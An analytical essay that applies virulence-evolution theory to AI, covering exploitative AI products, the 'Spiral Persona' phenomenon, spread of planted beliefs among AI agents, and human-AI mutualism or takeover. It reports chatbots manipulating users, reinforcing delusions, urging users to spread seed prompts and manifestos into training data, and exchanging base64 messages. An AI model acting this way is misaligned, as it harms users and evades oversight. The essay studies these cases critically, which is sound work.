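Protecting hosts from harm can increase virulence if it does not stop transmission. Vaccines for Marek's disease, a viral disease of poultry, keep chickens alive, but the birds can still catch the virus and pass it on. Strains that would once have killed their hosts too quickly to spread can persist in vaccinated flocks. The virus has become more virulent since vaccination began, which leaves unvaccinated birds worse off. In models, a vaccine that blocks infection completely does not have this effect.

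Hosts also differ in how vulnerable they are. *Virulence Evolution in Host Populations with Heterogeneous Immune Responses* (Barril and Vegué, 2026) models a population in which most hosts recover within days, while the vulnerable ones stay infected until they die. A parasite does best in hosts that recover by multiplying quickly before the immune system removes it, but in vulnerable hosts it does better by multiplying slowly, so that the host survives longer. Selection therefore favours mild strains when vulnerable hosts are fairly common and harsh strains when they are rare. A vulnerable host is more likely to die of the infection when harsh strains are favoured.

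The prediction that a higher *d*, the remaining term in the formula, favours virulence is one of the most widely accepted in the theory, but few experiments have tested it. In several, parasites became more virulent when researchers cut the hosts' lives short. In another, the biologists Ebert and Mangin kept replacing 80% of the hosts, and the parasite became less virulent. Theorists later explained that so much replacement had left fewer strains competing inside each host. A change that raises *d* can therefore still reduce virulence if it also weakens a pressure that the simple model leaves out.

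### Myxoma virus in rabbits

Much of the model's reputation comes from one case. In 1950, researchers released the myxoma virus in Australia to control European rabbits, which settlers had introduced and which had become serious pests. The virus causes only a harmless skin growth in its original host, a South American rabbit, but *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* reports that it reduced the number of European rabbits by more than 90%.

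The myxoma virus strain released in Australia in 1950 killed an estimated 99.8% of the rabbits it infected. *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* reports that within two years, strains that killed 90–99% had become dominant, even though people kept releasing virulent virus. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* (Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues, 2022) reports that most strains collected between 1951 and 1980 killed 60–95% of laboratory rabbits. This is the textbook example of a parasite becoming milder, but the milder strains still killed most of the rabbits they infected.

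Mosquitoes and fleas spread the virus by picking it up from infected skin. The original strain killed rabbits in about 10 to 12 days, which left the insects little time to pick it up. With the strains that replaced it, rabbits survived for 17 to 28 days on average. The mildest strains did poorly because the rabbits' immune systems could control them. Anderson and May used these data to support their model, but *Virulence evolution in response to vaccination* explains that they assumed all strains were equally transmissible. In their analysis, harsher strains benefited because rabbits took longer to clear them, but lost out because they killed more of the rabbits.

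Rabbits also evolved resistance, which spread. By the 1990s, some strains killed laboratory rabbits faster than the original had. They caused a new form of the disease, in which the immune system collapsed and bacteria often invaded the body. Kerr and colleagues tested five viruses from 2012 in susceptible laboratory rabbits. With three of them, every rabbit died or was put down within 13 days. With the mildest, five of six rabbits were still alive on day 19.

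Wild rabbits fared better than these results suggest. When researchers gave strains from the 1990s to wild rabbits of the same period, about half or fewer died. Kerr and colleagues think the virus became more aggressive because aggressive strains spread better among resistant rabbits, and that rabbits without this resistance now suffer the full effect. They also caution against comparing the old and new figures directly, because bacterial infection plays a large part in the new disease but did not in the old one.

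The first decades therefore fit the idea of an intermediate optimum, and the later ones show that the optimum can move when the hosts change. The virus also gained the ability to infect Iberian hares in 2018, and *Enrichment and Reduction of Microsatellite Regions in the Myxoma Virus Genome* reports that the virus is still causing a steep decline in their numbers.

### How well the model does in other tests

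Some other parasites behave roughly as the model predicts. A bacterium that causes swollen eyes in North American house finches spreads faster when the swelling is worse. *Experimental evidence for stabilizing selection on virulence in a bacterial pathogen* estimates that the bacterium's fitness is highest at an intermediate level of swelling. However, the number of bacteria in a bird had little direct effect on transmission, so the usual explanation, that faster multiplication causes both harm and spread, may not apply.

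A parasite that starts out less virulent than is best for its own spread should become more virulent. One fish virus did so after jumping from sockeye salmon to farmed rainbow trout in the late 1960s. Loeher, Kurath and colleagues (2025), in *Virulence evolution of a salmonid virus following a host jump*, infected both species with 16 samples collected over more than four decades. For the virus's trout lineage, an infected trout's odds of dying rose about 2.3% with each later year of collection, though the margin of error reached down to zero. In the warmer water typical of trout farms, the estimated chance of death at the lower dose was 19% for a sample from 1976 and 83% for one from 2016. The virulence of HIV fell in Uganda, did not change in Switzerland, and rose in Italy, the Netherlands and the United States.

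The curve relating virulence to transmission has proved hard to measure. Ben-Ami (2017), in *The virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer*, examined 938 water fleas infected with a bacterium that releases its spores when the host dies. Spore production levelled off at intermediate virulence, as the model predicts, but rose again in the hosts that lived longest, which would favour lower virulence. Kun and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of only nine studies that found a curve of roughly the expected shape, but the result was not statistically significant.

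Bull and Lauring (2014), in *Theory and Empiricism in Virulence Evolution*, raise a more serious objection. Many common human viruses spread very well and kill less than 1% of the people they infect. Slightly harsher strains should therefore spread more while losing very little to host deaths, and take over, but nobody has seen this happen. Something other than host death must be limiting these viruses, perhaps the immune system or a ceiling on how fast they can multiply. Harm may also come too late to affect transmission. Deaths from COVID-19, for example, usually occur after the patient has stopped being infectious.

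Levin also discusses explanations in which selection does not favour virulence. The harm may be a side effect of a trait that evolved for another purpose. Or a strain may win the competition inside one host by damaging that host so badly that the infection does not spread to others.

On this evidence, the model is more useful for predicting whether a parasite will become more or less harmful than for predicting how harmful it will be. Even the direction is uncertain when several conditions change at once.

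### Applying the terms to AI

To use the model for AI, we have to decide what each term stands for. Suppose an AI system sustains itself by taking money, time or data from its users, or from a firm that uses it, in ways that leave them worse off.

| Term | In a parasite | In an AI that lives off users or firms |
|---|---|---|
| Host | An infected organism | A user or firm that has adopted the system |
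| Transmission, *b*(*v*) | New infections per unit of time | New adoptions that each existing one leads to per unit of time |
| Virulence, *v* | Extra death rate | Rate at which exploitation ends the relationship, through ruin or departure |
| Other endings, *d* | Recovery or unrelated death | Replacement by another product, or a user who moves on for unrelated reasons |
| R0 | New infections per infected host | New adoptions per adoption |

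A trade-off is plausible. Revenue from exploited users can pay for advertising and computing power, and a product that takes more of people's time may be more visible to their friends. But exploited users may also run out of money, leave or warn others.

If the curve has the saturating shape, rapid replacement of AI products would favour heavier exploitation. This is an inference from the model, and nobody has observed it. Suppose that 4% of a product's users leave each month for reasons unrelated to how it treats them. Without exploitation, the average user would stay for 25 months. If new products arrive so often that 16% leave each month, the average stay falls to about six months, and with *k* at 0.25 the most successful rate of exploitation doubles. Each product would then drive away a smaller share of its users, as in the earlier example, but people who moved from one such product to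 the next would always face the higher rate.

Replacement has this effect only if the lineage loses the user. When a company moves its subscribers to a new version of the same model, the lineage keeps them, much as a parasite passes from a host to the host's offspring, and selection still favours keeping them in good condition. The pressure to exploit users should be greater where people switch between unrelated products. Ebert and Mangin's experiment also suggests that fast turnover can reduce harm if it leaves fewer rivals competing for each host. *Persona Parasitology*, an essay that applies the theory to chatbot personas, suggests that replacing models within months might favour generalists or cause many lineages to die out.

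The other conditions have counterparts in AI too, though these are also inferences. Several apps that compete for one person's attention resemble unrelated strains in one host, since an app that takes less attention leaves more for the others. An agent template that a firm copies only when it opens a new branch depends on the firm's success, which should favour restraint. A template stored on many servers can outlast any one customer, so it depends less on each of them. A market where many people have not yet tried AI resembles the start of an epidemic, when harsher strains do best.

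Protection could work as it did in chickens. Insurance that covers a firm's losses from a harmful AI system, but gives the firm no reason to stop using it, would let systems that do more harm persist. If only a few users are easily exploited, a system may gain so much from treating everyone aggressively that losing those few hardly matters. Harm that appears years after a user has recommended a product would barely affect the product's spread.

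### What the comparison lacks

In the model, harm counts only if it ends the relationship. A product that made people lonely or poorer for years without losing them as users would have a virulence close to zero, so low virulence doesn't mean that people are doing well. The formula also has no term for benefits, although people mostly adopt AI because they get something from it.

Users and firms can compare AI systems, read reviews and sue, unlike the hosts in the model. Regulators can remove a product that is still spreading. Developers can also update every copy of a system at once, and AI lineages mix more freely than strains of a virus. *Persona Parasitology* adds that an AI system, unlike a parasite, might work out how to spread without waiting for selection. Such a system might also find a way around a trade-off that would constrain a virus.

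The most important missing evidence is a measurement of the trade-off. El and Zou's sales experiment comes close to measuring one half of it, but its simulated buyers each made a single choice, so it couldn't measure how many customers a dishonest seller would eventually lose. To measure both halves, researchers would need versions of one product that exploit users to different degrees, and records of how many people each version attracts and drives away. Without such data, we can't say whether selection would make a parasitic AI milder or harsher.

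## The view that self-copying ideas use AI to exploit people

So far, the parasite in this comparison has been an AI product that lives off its users. Some writers suggest that it could instead be an idea, with both people and AI models as its hosts. The AI would only have to produce text that people or other AIs pass on. It would not have to be selfish or even outlast a single conversation.

### Memes and the third replicator

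Dawkins introduced memes in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), giving tunes, catchphrases and ways of building arches as examples. A meme can spread even if it does no good to the people who pass it on. Some chain letters, for example, contain little besides a promise of luck to people who forward them and a threat of misfortune to those who don't.

In *The Meme Machine* (1999), the psychologist Susan Blackmore argued that once our ancestors could imitate one another, memes began to evolve in their own right and helped to shape human brains into better copying equipment. In a 2008 TED talk, she proposed a third replicator after genes and memes, the "teme" (short for "technological meme"), which is information that machines copy, vary and select without human involvement. In her account, each replicator starts out on equipment that the previous one produced. Genes built the brains that copied memes,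 and people used what they had learned from one another to build the computers that copy temes.

Whether an idea is a meme or a teme depends on whether people or machines select it. If someone forwards a joke by email, a machine copies it, but a person chose it, so the joke is still a meme. Machines did little of the selecting in 2008, but they can do much more now. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite a pool of prompts over many generations, guided by how well each prompt's message spread among other AI agents. People designed this process, so it was selective breeding, but machines varied, copied and scored the prompts.

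Blackmore expects this process to depend on people only for a while. In a 2009 article for New Scientist, she compared us to the bacteria that became mitochondria, the parts of our cells that supply energy. We run the power stations and build the computers that machines depend on, and we get services in return. The danger comes when machines can copy and maintain themselves. She pointed out in the talk that they would not need air or a mild climate, so they could keep running even if the planet became uninhabitable for humans.

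In this scenario, AI displaces people through indifference, and as in Hendrycks's version, it must be self-sufficient to do so. Blackmore doesn't show that people would let machines become self-sufficient, though she doubts that we control technology as much as we suppose. Until then, an idea that spreads through machines still depends on people to let it spread, and whether it harms them is an open question.

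### Whether people copy ideas at all

The main objection to memetics is that people reconstruct ideas instead of copying them. The anthropologist Dan Sperber made this case in *An Objection to the Memetic Approach to Culture* (2000). Someone who hears a story usually keeps the gist and fills in the rest from what they already know. For Sperber, the new version counts as a copy only if the original caused it, the two are alike, and the likeness comes from information in the original. Laughter can spread through a room, and each laugh resembles the last, but it fails the third condition because hearing a laugh only triggers something people could already do.

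If most of culture works like laughter, human psychology explains the forms ideas take much better than selection among variants does. Dawkins had already answered a similar objection in his foreword to Blackmore's book, using the example of a folded paper boat. A child who makes a crooked fold does not pass on the crookedness, because the next child can see that the edges were supposed to meet. Instructions can therefore survive many retellings. But the next child corrects the fold by guessing what the first one intended, which is also reconstruction.

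Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd gave a better reply in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture* (2002), arguing that selection does not need faithful copying. Even if people's minds pull every retelling towards one of a few standard versions, those versions can still compete, and the one that people most like to pass on will become more common. This agrees with Godfrey-Smith's view that offspring need only resemble their parents. But the reply still leaves psychology to determine which versions are available to select from.

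With chatbots, software copies a prompt character by character, and the model then composes an answer to it from what it learned in training. So when the same kind of text appears in many people's chats, it matters a great deal how much of it came from the prompt and how much was already in the model.

### Spiral Personas

Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, published in September 2025, provides the one detailed case for testing these ideas. It describes chatbot characters that told their users they had awakened and induced them to post text that brought out similar characters elsewhere. Lopez called them Spiral Personas because so many wrote about "the Spiral", a loosely defined symbol of AI unity and self-awareness.

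Lopez looked through hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, working by hand in case an AI assistant sabotaged the search. Almost nothing fitted the pattern before January 2025. A few cases appeared in the following months, and the number rose suddenly at the start of April. The great majority began with GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's main model.

In a typical case, someone with an ordinary or long-dormant account announced that their AI had woken up. They posted an introduction on its behalf, which the AI had mostly written. Before long, nearly everything they posted was by or about the AI. The person and the AI often called themselves a "dyad". CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a follow-up that Lopez published in March 2026, reports that about 30% of cases led to some kind of project.

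Many of these projects helped the pattern spread. A "seed" was a short prompt that brought out a Spiral Persona in someone else's chatbot. A "spore" was a longer record of a particular persona that let its user restore the persona in a new chat or move it to another company's model. Some users founded forums, and some wrote manifestos with the stated aim of getting them into the training data of future models.

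Users also pasted messages between two chatbots so that they could talk. One pair switched to base64, a standard text encoding that few people can read at sight. Lopez decoded the messages and found that they included a ban on lethal force, a schedule for posting on social media, and a first task for new recruits, which was to paste a seed-like text into several AI systems and report back.

Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half of them produced the expected kind of persona. This is some evidence that the text itself has an effect, but it would be more useful to know how often the same thing happens with equally mystical prompts written by people who had never heard of the Spiral.

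Lopez uses the word "parasite" only when the user is harmed. Psychosis was uncommon, and some personas seemed to help their users. But Lopez judged most of them harmful, mainly because they reinforced false beliefs, including users' inflated sense of their own importance.

### What the sample can support

Lopez recorded 115 specific cases on Reddit. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026) reports Lopez's estimate of about 10,000 cases across several platforms at one point in 2025, and calls the number uncertain. A search of public posts misses people who talked to a persona but never posted about it, so the sample can't be used to estimate what share of personas got their users to spread anything.

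Lopez's evidence also has no comparison group. Lopez names heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but people with those traits may be more common anyway on the forums Lopez looked at. One person decided both which accounts fitted the pattern and which users had come to harm, based on posts that an AI had largely written.

A reader of the original post objected that it says too little about what the users believed. The reader argued that people who think a sentient being is trapped and in distress will naturally post odd texts to help it, and that this is misguided altruism more than infection. The reader compared Lopez's approach to a study of Christianity that counted how often Christians mention Christ but never asked whether they believe in him. Another reader answered that the process works whether or not the beliefs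 are true, because versions that claim sentience and ask for rights will spread better. The first reader replied that this still relies on psychology, since someone has to explain why those claims move people.

That exchange repeats the dispute over memetics on a small scale, and the objector seems to have the stronger argument. "The versions that spread are the ones that spread" predicts nothing until we know what makes people pass them on. But on the narrower point about altruism, Lopez fairly answers that a user can be willing, well-meaning and happy and still be harmed by the relationship.

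### The text as the parasite

Lopez treats the persona as the agent, but Raymond Douglas disagrees in *Persona Parasitology*. He thinks the replicator is a pattern of information that can live in both models and people, much as a virus lives in cells, and that the persona is closer to a symptom.

If so, a persona's character is weak evidence about the pattern it belongs to. A persona may sincerely want peaceful coexistence while belonging to a pattern that spread because it takes over its users' time. Its sincerity may even help the pattern spread, since it leads people to trust the persona. Douglas applies the same reasoning to distress. A persona that says it dreads the end of a chat gives its user a reason to save it and post about it, so selection could favour expressions of suffering whether or not anything suffers. He thinks we still shouldn't ignore what personas say about themselves,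 but that their good intentions are no reason to be less cautious.

The logic is sound and fits the broad sense of selfishness, which requires no intent. But it also makes the theory equally compatible with a friendly persona and a menacing one, so only measurements of spread and harm could test it.

### Four routes and the harm expected from each

In the biologists' trade-off model, the way a parasite spreads affects how much it can harm its host without reducing its own spread. Douglas applies this model to four routes of transmission.

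A persona in a lasting relationship survives because the same person keeps coming back. A user who pastes a persona's description into one new chat every day makes 365 copies of the text in a year, but only 30 if they break down after a month. Douglas therefore expects this route to favour mild personas, perhaps even mutualists, though he worries about ones that extract as much devotion as possible from people who can still just about function. However, none of the copies reaches another person, so this route sustains existing cases without creating new ones.

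Private conversations can also go very badly. In one case in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), the user showed the chatbot articles that contradicted its claims to sentience. The chatbot dismissed them and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered something others wanted to suppress. Another user came to believe they had to kill OpenAI employees. Individual cases can't refute the prediction, which concerns what selection favours over time, but they show that a one-to-one relationship doesn't guarantee restraint.

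When users post in public, they carry the pattern to others roughly as a mosquito carries malaria. They need to function only long enough to post, so the pattern can do them more harm and still spread. Douglas argues that a visibly unwell person makes a poor advocate, which favors less harm, but that a dramatic breakdown attracts attention, which favors more. However, *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026) relays a report by The Verge that many of the accounts drew little or no engagement. If hardly anyone picks up the pattern from a post, selection through this route will have very little effect.

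Douglas expects the most harmful patterns to spread through training data, because a person has to upload a manifesto only once, and the pattern can keep spreading even if that person has a breakdown afterwards. An experiment in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) shows that something like this is possible. Researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on the writing of a "bliss" persona, then gave it unrelated opening lines, such as news of a teenager winning a science competition. One of the resulting documents included the line "I am the Spiral, and I remember", a description of itself as a seed text, and a request that readers share it. But the finding in the paper's title is that repeated training of this kind is mostly idempotent, meaning that further rounds add little. This makes the result less alarming than if the trait grew stronger in every generation.

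This route is also slow, since a generation lasts as long as it takes to train and release a new model. Developers control it too, and both Lopez and Douglas suggest filtering Spiral material out of the training data.

Douglas has a different worry about ideas that spread from AI to AI. If no person takes part in the spread, nothing selects against harm to people. He isn't sure that harm would follow, but he points out that many of the worst human pandemics came from animals.

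Papadopoulos and colleagues tested this route directly. In one set-up, six AI agents shared a coding project. One began with a planted belief and could only send messages to the others. The researchers counted another agent as infected only if, at the end, its memory file clearly argued for the belief. A belief in the dominance of AI over people spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, a Qwen model and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. A love of whales spread more easily, and in one team of Claude Haiku agents it led to a "cetacean acoustic preservation project".

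The way developers had trained the hosts created selection against harm on this route. This protection is uneven because it depends on which models the agents run on, but other defences worked well. When the first agent could reach only one other, the belief seldom spread through that one to the rest. A short warning about self-spreading ideas in an agent's instructions made it almost completely immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited.

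Outside the laboratory, AI agents can already exchange ideas on a social network called Moltbook. According to New Humanist's *Artificial intelligence agents seem to have created their own religion, Crustafarianism*, the network had 1.5 million registered accounts within four days of its launch in January 2026, and an agent there soon announced a new religion. However, an agent's owner can tell it what to post, so the episode is weak evidence of what agents would pass on if left alone.

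### Douglas's predictions at the end of 2026

Douglas made four predictions: that variants would specialise by route, that they would converge on features that help them spread, that they would evolve to get around countermeasures, and that harm would divide into mild cases and severe ones. He considered the first prediction the easiest to falsify and named late 2026 as the time to check it.

The predicted divergence between personas has mostly not happened. Douglas wrote that if the phenomenon still looked uniform by then, this would be evidence against strong selection, and that personas that used several routes at once would count against the whole approach. In August 2026, TechRepublic was still describing the same themes across platforms and different companies' models. The cases Lopez described also mixed routes. The same user might keep up a private relationship, post in public, write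 for future training data and paste messages between chatbots.

The commercial products that Pollak surveyed in *Spiralware* in August 2026 are more varied. Pollak, who studies AI-associated delusions, found apps that speak as the user's "higher self" and others that imitate a famous guru. One character, the Architect, began as a free custom version of ChatGPT. Within about eighteen months, it had become a premium feature on a streaming service, and its creator was consulting it by phone at Stonehenge on a paid pilgrimage. These products suit different customers, as Douglas expected of his strains. But entrepreneurs designed them and decide which to keep, so they are better examples of domestication.

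Douglas had allowed for this result. He wrote that if the number of people involved stayed small, there might be too few generations for variants to diverge. That is a reasonable excuse, but he also conceded that the framework would then be of little use for prediction.

The prediction about convergence has held up slightly better. Douglas expected behaviours such as seeking continuity, campaigning for AI rights and spreading seeds to persist, and the imagery of spirals and alchemical symbols to drift. The behaviours have persisted, but Lopez had documented them before Douglas made the prediction. The imagery has been more stable than he expected. When Papadopoulos and colleagues evolved prompts to spread quite different beliefs, the prompts repeatedly converged on the same language about consciousness and persistence, with words such as "resonance", "mirrors" and "echoes". This makes it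 more likely that the imagery is partly functional, as Douglas had guessed it might be. But the model rewriting the prompts may simply have learned to associate such language with ideas that spread.

Douglas expected subtler personas to appear within months of any serious attempt to suppress them. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, and in May 2026 it began giving ChatGPT summaries of earlier safety-relevant conversations so that it could detect risks that build up over time. Neither Lopez's follow-up nor the later press coverage describes a strain that evolved to get around such measures. Users instead moved their personas to other models, as they had from early on. Douglas also suggested asking whether any evasion looked like the product of reasoning or of selection. The decoded messages, with their posting schedule and their instructions to test a text and report back, look more like the product of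 reasoning.

We can't judge the prediction about harm, because nobody has measured harm in a representative sample. Newspapers report tragedies and contented users mostly keep quiet, so the public record would look divided even if most cases fell in the middle.

### The explanation from GPT-4o's training

On a simpler account, which doesn't involve a parasite, GPT-4o's training rewarded it for responses that people liked, and some users love a certain kind of vaguely spiritual talk. The model learned to produce such talk when a conversation was heading that way, and then to steer conversations towards it. On this view, thousands of users met similar personas because they were all using the same model. A commenter on Douglas's essay argues along these lines, comparing GPT-4o to a cult leader who discovers a talent for mystical speech and finds that people reward it. The commenter thinks the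 best evidence for this account is that new cases stopped forming at scale once GPT-4o was gone.

Several observations fit this account. Lopez found that GPT-4o took up Spiral themes without a seed and with little encouragement, whereas other models mostly continued what GPT-4o had started. Some users were upset to find that strangers had posted "their" insights, which suggests that the themes arose separately in each conversation. Nyx (2026), in *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"*, adds that chatbots learn from largely the same text, so agreement among them is weak evidence that one copied another.

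Similar material also appears when no user has passed it on. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly revised itself in pursuit of happiness. It took on a series of named characters, including the Weaver, the Prism and the Gardener, and each criticised the one before. In one run, the Gardener or a similar character appeared four times in twenty rounds. Gemini 3's training data may have included Spiral posts. But TechRepublic reports that Lopez also got Spiral-like behaviour from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data ends in August 2024, too early to include them.

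In Sperber's terms, a seed seems to trigger a persona, as one laugh triggers another, more than it gives instructions for one, as a recipe would, because much of the persona is already in the model. The text still makes some difference, since spores carried individual personas from GPT-4o to Claude, Gemini and others, including details that those models are unlikely to have invented independently.

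It is less clear what in GPT-4o's training was responsible. *the alignment problem is upstream of the model*, a blog post written with AI assistance, says that in April 2025 OpenAI released a version that its safety team had flagged as sycophantic, and that users who tested it came back more often. This would be a plain case of a firm selecting for engagement. But the release that drew most of the public complaints came on April 25, and Lopez dates the surge to the beginning of the month. Lopez suspects an update on March 27. ChatGPT's ability to remember past chats, which many users credited, officially arrived on April 10, also a little late to have started the surge.

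The evidence from GPT-4o's retirement is weaker than it first looks. OpenAI withdrew the model on August 7, 2025 and restored it within days, after a campaign by users, some of whose messages appeared to have been written by GPT-4o. It retired the model again in February 2026. According to CivAI, about half of the accounts that Lopez was tracking stopped posting about the Spiral between the first retirement and March 2026. GPT-4o was available for most of that time, so its absence can't be the whole reason they stopped. People also give up other online interests after a few months, and Lopez had no group of such people for comparison.

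Tracking old accounts measures how long users stay active, but replication depends on how many new users each one brings in. If half of a group stops every seven months, the average user continues for about ten months. The number of users would then hold steady if each recruited one other in that time, but nobody has counted recruits. If users kept stopping at that rate, only about 30% of the accounts would still have been active by August 2026. TechRepublic reports about half, which may mean that a committed core remains or may just repeat the earlier count.

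According to TechRepublic, The Verge found that Spiral posts fell sharply after February 2026. This is stronger evidence because it counts posts in general instead of following the same people. It favours the view that GPT-4o was producing most of the cases, since a self-sustaining pattern already present in several other models should have declined less after the loss of one. But a parasite that lost its main host would also decline, so the fall doesn't completely rule out Douglas's account.

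Nyx proposes an experiment that would better separate the two explanations. Researchers would train two models that differ only in whether their data includes the Spiral posts from 2025 onwards, then ask both neutral questions about what happens between chats. If both answered in the same peculiar vocabulary, the posts could not be its source. If only the model trained on the posts did, copying would explain much more.

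Because GPT-4o was a closed model, OpenAI held the only copies and could stop running them. Douglas notes that few of the users involved would have known how to fine-tune an open model to replace it. If a model with published weights behaved the same way, no company could retire it.

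## The view that mutual dependence leads to partnership

GPT-4o could run only while OpenAI chose to run it, and AI in general still depends on people for electricity, hardware and repairs. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, Samuel Butler predicted that this kind of dependence would lead machines to treat people kindly. He argued that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably be better off than before. He reasoned that people depend on their animals and generally treat them kindly, and that machines would likewise need people to feed them, repair them and build their offspring.

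Butler himself limited this argument to the time before machines can reproduce without help, and he noticed that people had an interest in making such reproduction possible. He ended his letter by demanding the destruction of every machine. The argument reappears in his later novel *Erewhon* as the view of people who are too ready to accept a "dishonourable" future, and the passage describes their attitude as a danger.

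If machines depended on people as farmers depend on livestock, they would not necessarily treat people kindly. A farmer needs the herd more than any one cow, and looks after a cow for as long as she is useful. Horses lost most of their work to engines, and far fewer people keep them now. Machines that depended on people would have a reason to keep enough of them alive and able to work, but not to let them run their own lives.

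A century later, Farmer and Belin (1990), a physicist and a lawyer, described in *Artificial Life* how the dependence might end. They expected organisms of human design to emerge within fifty to a hundred years. At first, people would modify the organisms' "genomes" for the benefit of both sides, much as engineers revise the blueprints of cars. Farmer and Belin called this symbiotic. But people might later give the organisms control of their own genome, while economic and political pressure pushed them towards human intelligence and beyond. The organisms could then compete with us.

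People would have lost control of their partner's reproduction, though Farmer and Belin don't say outright that the symbiosis would end. They see good as well as bad in this, comparing humanity to parents who are both proud and sad when their children grow so far beyond them that they become strangers.

### How exploitation turns into mutualism

Dependence alone doesn't make a partner cooperative, because parasites depend on their hosts too. Biologists explain mutualism by asking what happens to a partner that takes too much.

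Shared reproduction restrains such a partner, much as it restrains parasites that pass from parent to offspring. Suppose a microbe can help its host, which gives the host 10% more offspring, all carrying the microbe, but reduces the microbe's spread to unrelated hosts by 20%. If a share *v* of the microbe's new hosts are offspring of its present host, helping changes its total spread by 0.10*v* − 0.20(1 − *v*), which is positive only when *v* is above two-thirds. Below that, selection favours a microbe that doesn't help, even though it needs a host just as much.

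Selection on pairs can also protect the weaker competitor in a pair, as in an experiment that Rainey (2023) describes in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*. Each of 60 small wells held two strains of a bacterium, one glowing green and the other red. The green cells grew faster. Every two days, the researchers discarded half of the mixtures and started two new ones from each of the rest. When they chose the survivors at random, green had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they kept the mixtures closest to equal parts red and green, both strains persisted. However, the researchers set the criterion for survival, so this was selective breeding, and the two strains did not help each other at the start.

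Partners that reproduce separately need other protection against cheating. One defence is to switch partners. Some reef fish visit "cleaner" fish that eat their parasites, and a customer whose cleaner bites off healthy tissue can go to a different one. Another is to punish cheats. Soybeans house bacteria that supply them with nitrogen, and they cut the oxygen supply to root nodules whose bacteria stop providing it. These defences require the injured partner to notice the cheating and to have an alternative or something to withhold. The same conditions apply to people who buy AI, and they may find cheating increasingly hard to notice.

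### What the mitochondrion gave up

The partnership behind complex cells began when a bacterium, the ancestor of mitochondria, came to live inside another kind of microbe, an archaeon. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, emphasises how unequal the result was. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, including the bacterium, which lost most of its genes.

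Human mitochondria can't survive outside the cell and have only 37 genes, whereas free-living bacteria usually have thousands. Even so, few bacteria have left more copies of themselves than mitochondria have.

Even the partnership between mitochondria and their host cells needs a way to limit conflict. Animals usually inherit mitochondria from only one parent. Rainey explains that if both parents passed them on, rival mitochondria would probably conflict inside the offspring and harm it, and nothing would stop damaging mitochondrial mutations from spreading.

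### How mutualisms break down

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, draws on ecological research which found that mutualism is usually conditional. It can turn into exploitation when circumstances change or when one side can shift its burdens onto the other. Many plants, for example, trade sugar for phosphorus with fungi that live on their roots. In heavily fertilised soil, the plant no longer needs the trade. It may stop supplying the fungus, or it may keep losing sugar and get little in return.

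A partnership between people and AI could break down in two ways. An AI that got its power and repairs from other machines might abandon people, or people might keep paying for an AI that had stopped helping them. Growing dependence makes the second outcome more likely, because people who can't work without a particular system can't easily stop using it.

Parts of an organism can also break away and evolve as separate lineages. Transmissible cancers, for example, began as ordinary body cells but now pass from animal to animal in dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish. Rainey uses them as evidence that something produced by an organism can threaten that organism once it starts reproducing independently. These cancers are the closest biological counterpart to Farmer and Belin's self-modifying tools.

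### Humans and AI as one evolutionary individual

Rainey and Hochberg take the comparison with the complex cell furthest in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025). They argue that as people and AI become more dependent on each other, selection could begin to act on the two together. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, people might supply reproduction and energy in such a partnership while AI handled information. The institute lists early signs, including AI's influence on people's choice of partner, careers and access to education.

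Rainey argues that influence of this kind creates a new individual only if children inherit the partnership along with their parents' genes. In his example, a law requires everyone to have an AI device, and parents copy what their AI has learned to their child's device. Human-AI pairs would then meet Lewontin's conditions. The law would act as a scaffold, an external source of the heredity that the pairs lacked. Rainey expects selection to make the partners more dependent on each other until they no longer need the law. He also worries that a state or a religious group could insert its own aims into what parents pass on.

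Rainey later compared this route with two others. A persistent AI system that everyone uses would affect which people do well, but it would not create human-AI pairs that have offspring. AI lineages that reproduce by themselves could form partnerships with people, but their interests might diverge, and the partnerships would need partner choice, sanctions or policing to last.

Today's language models are closest to the first of these, as Rainey says. This is a serious obstacle to inheritance within families. When a company sends the same update to every phone, it can erase differences that parents would otherwise pass on, and selection can't act on pairs that are all alike.

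Human generations are also long. Suppose one kind of pair has 10% more surviving children than the rest and starts as 1% of the population. It would take about 48 generations to make up half the population, or 1,200 years at 25 years per generation. With release cycles of three months to a year, AI lineages would go through 1,200 to 4,800 generations in that time, and selection among them could easily outpace selection among the pairs.

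Rainey calls the transition "imminently realizable", which may be true of the law but not of the adaptation that is supposed to follow. He argues that dependence could grow quickly because AI, unlike a hammer, learns and reacts immediately. It probably could, but dependence that grows through learning has not passed through generations of selection on pairs, so we can't assume that it benefits both partners.

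Businesses might provide a faster route. If a business stored its routines, knowledge and decision rules in a portable AI, someone could copy the AI to a new site, where it would recruit new staff. The business would then have offspring that resembled it, and the market could select among them. Rainey expects these businesses to select, train and keep people according to how well they comply with the AI. This version seems more plausible, but it offers people less protection. Each new business would inherit its AI but hire its people, so its success would not depend on whether those people had children or lived well after they left.

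### Whether this would count as survival

Rainey allows that people could become the subordinate partner, essential but not in control, like mitochondria in a cell. Selection would act on the human-AI composite regardless of where its parts came from, so the part best placed to coordinate information and reproduction could take control, and having created AI would not protect people from this.

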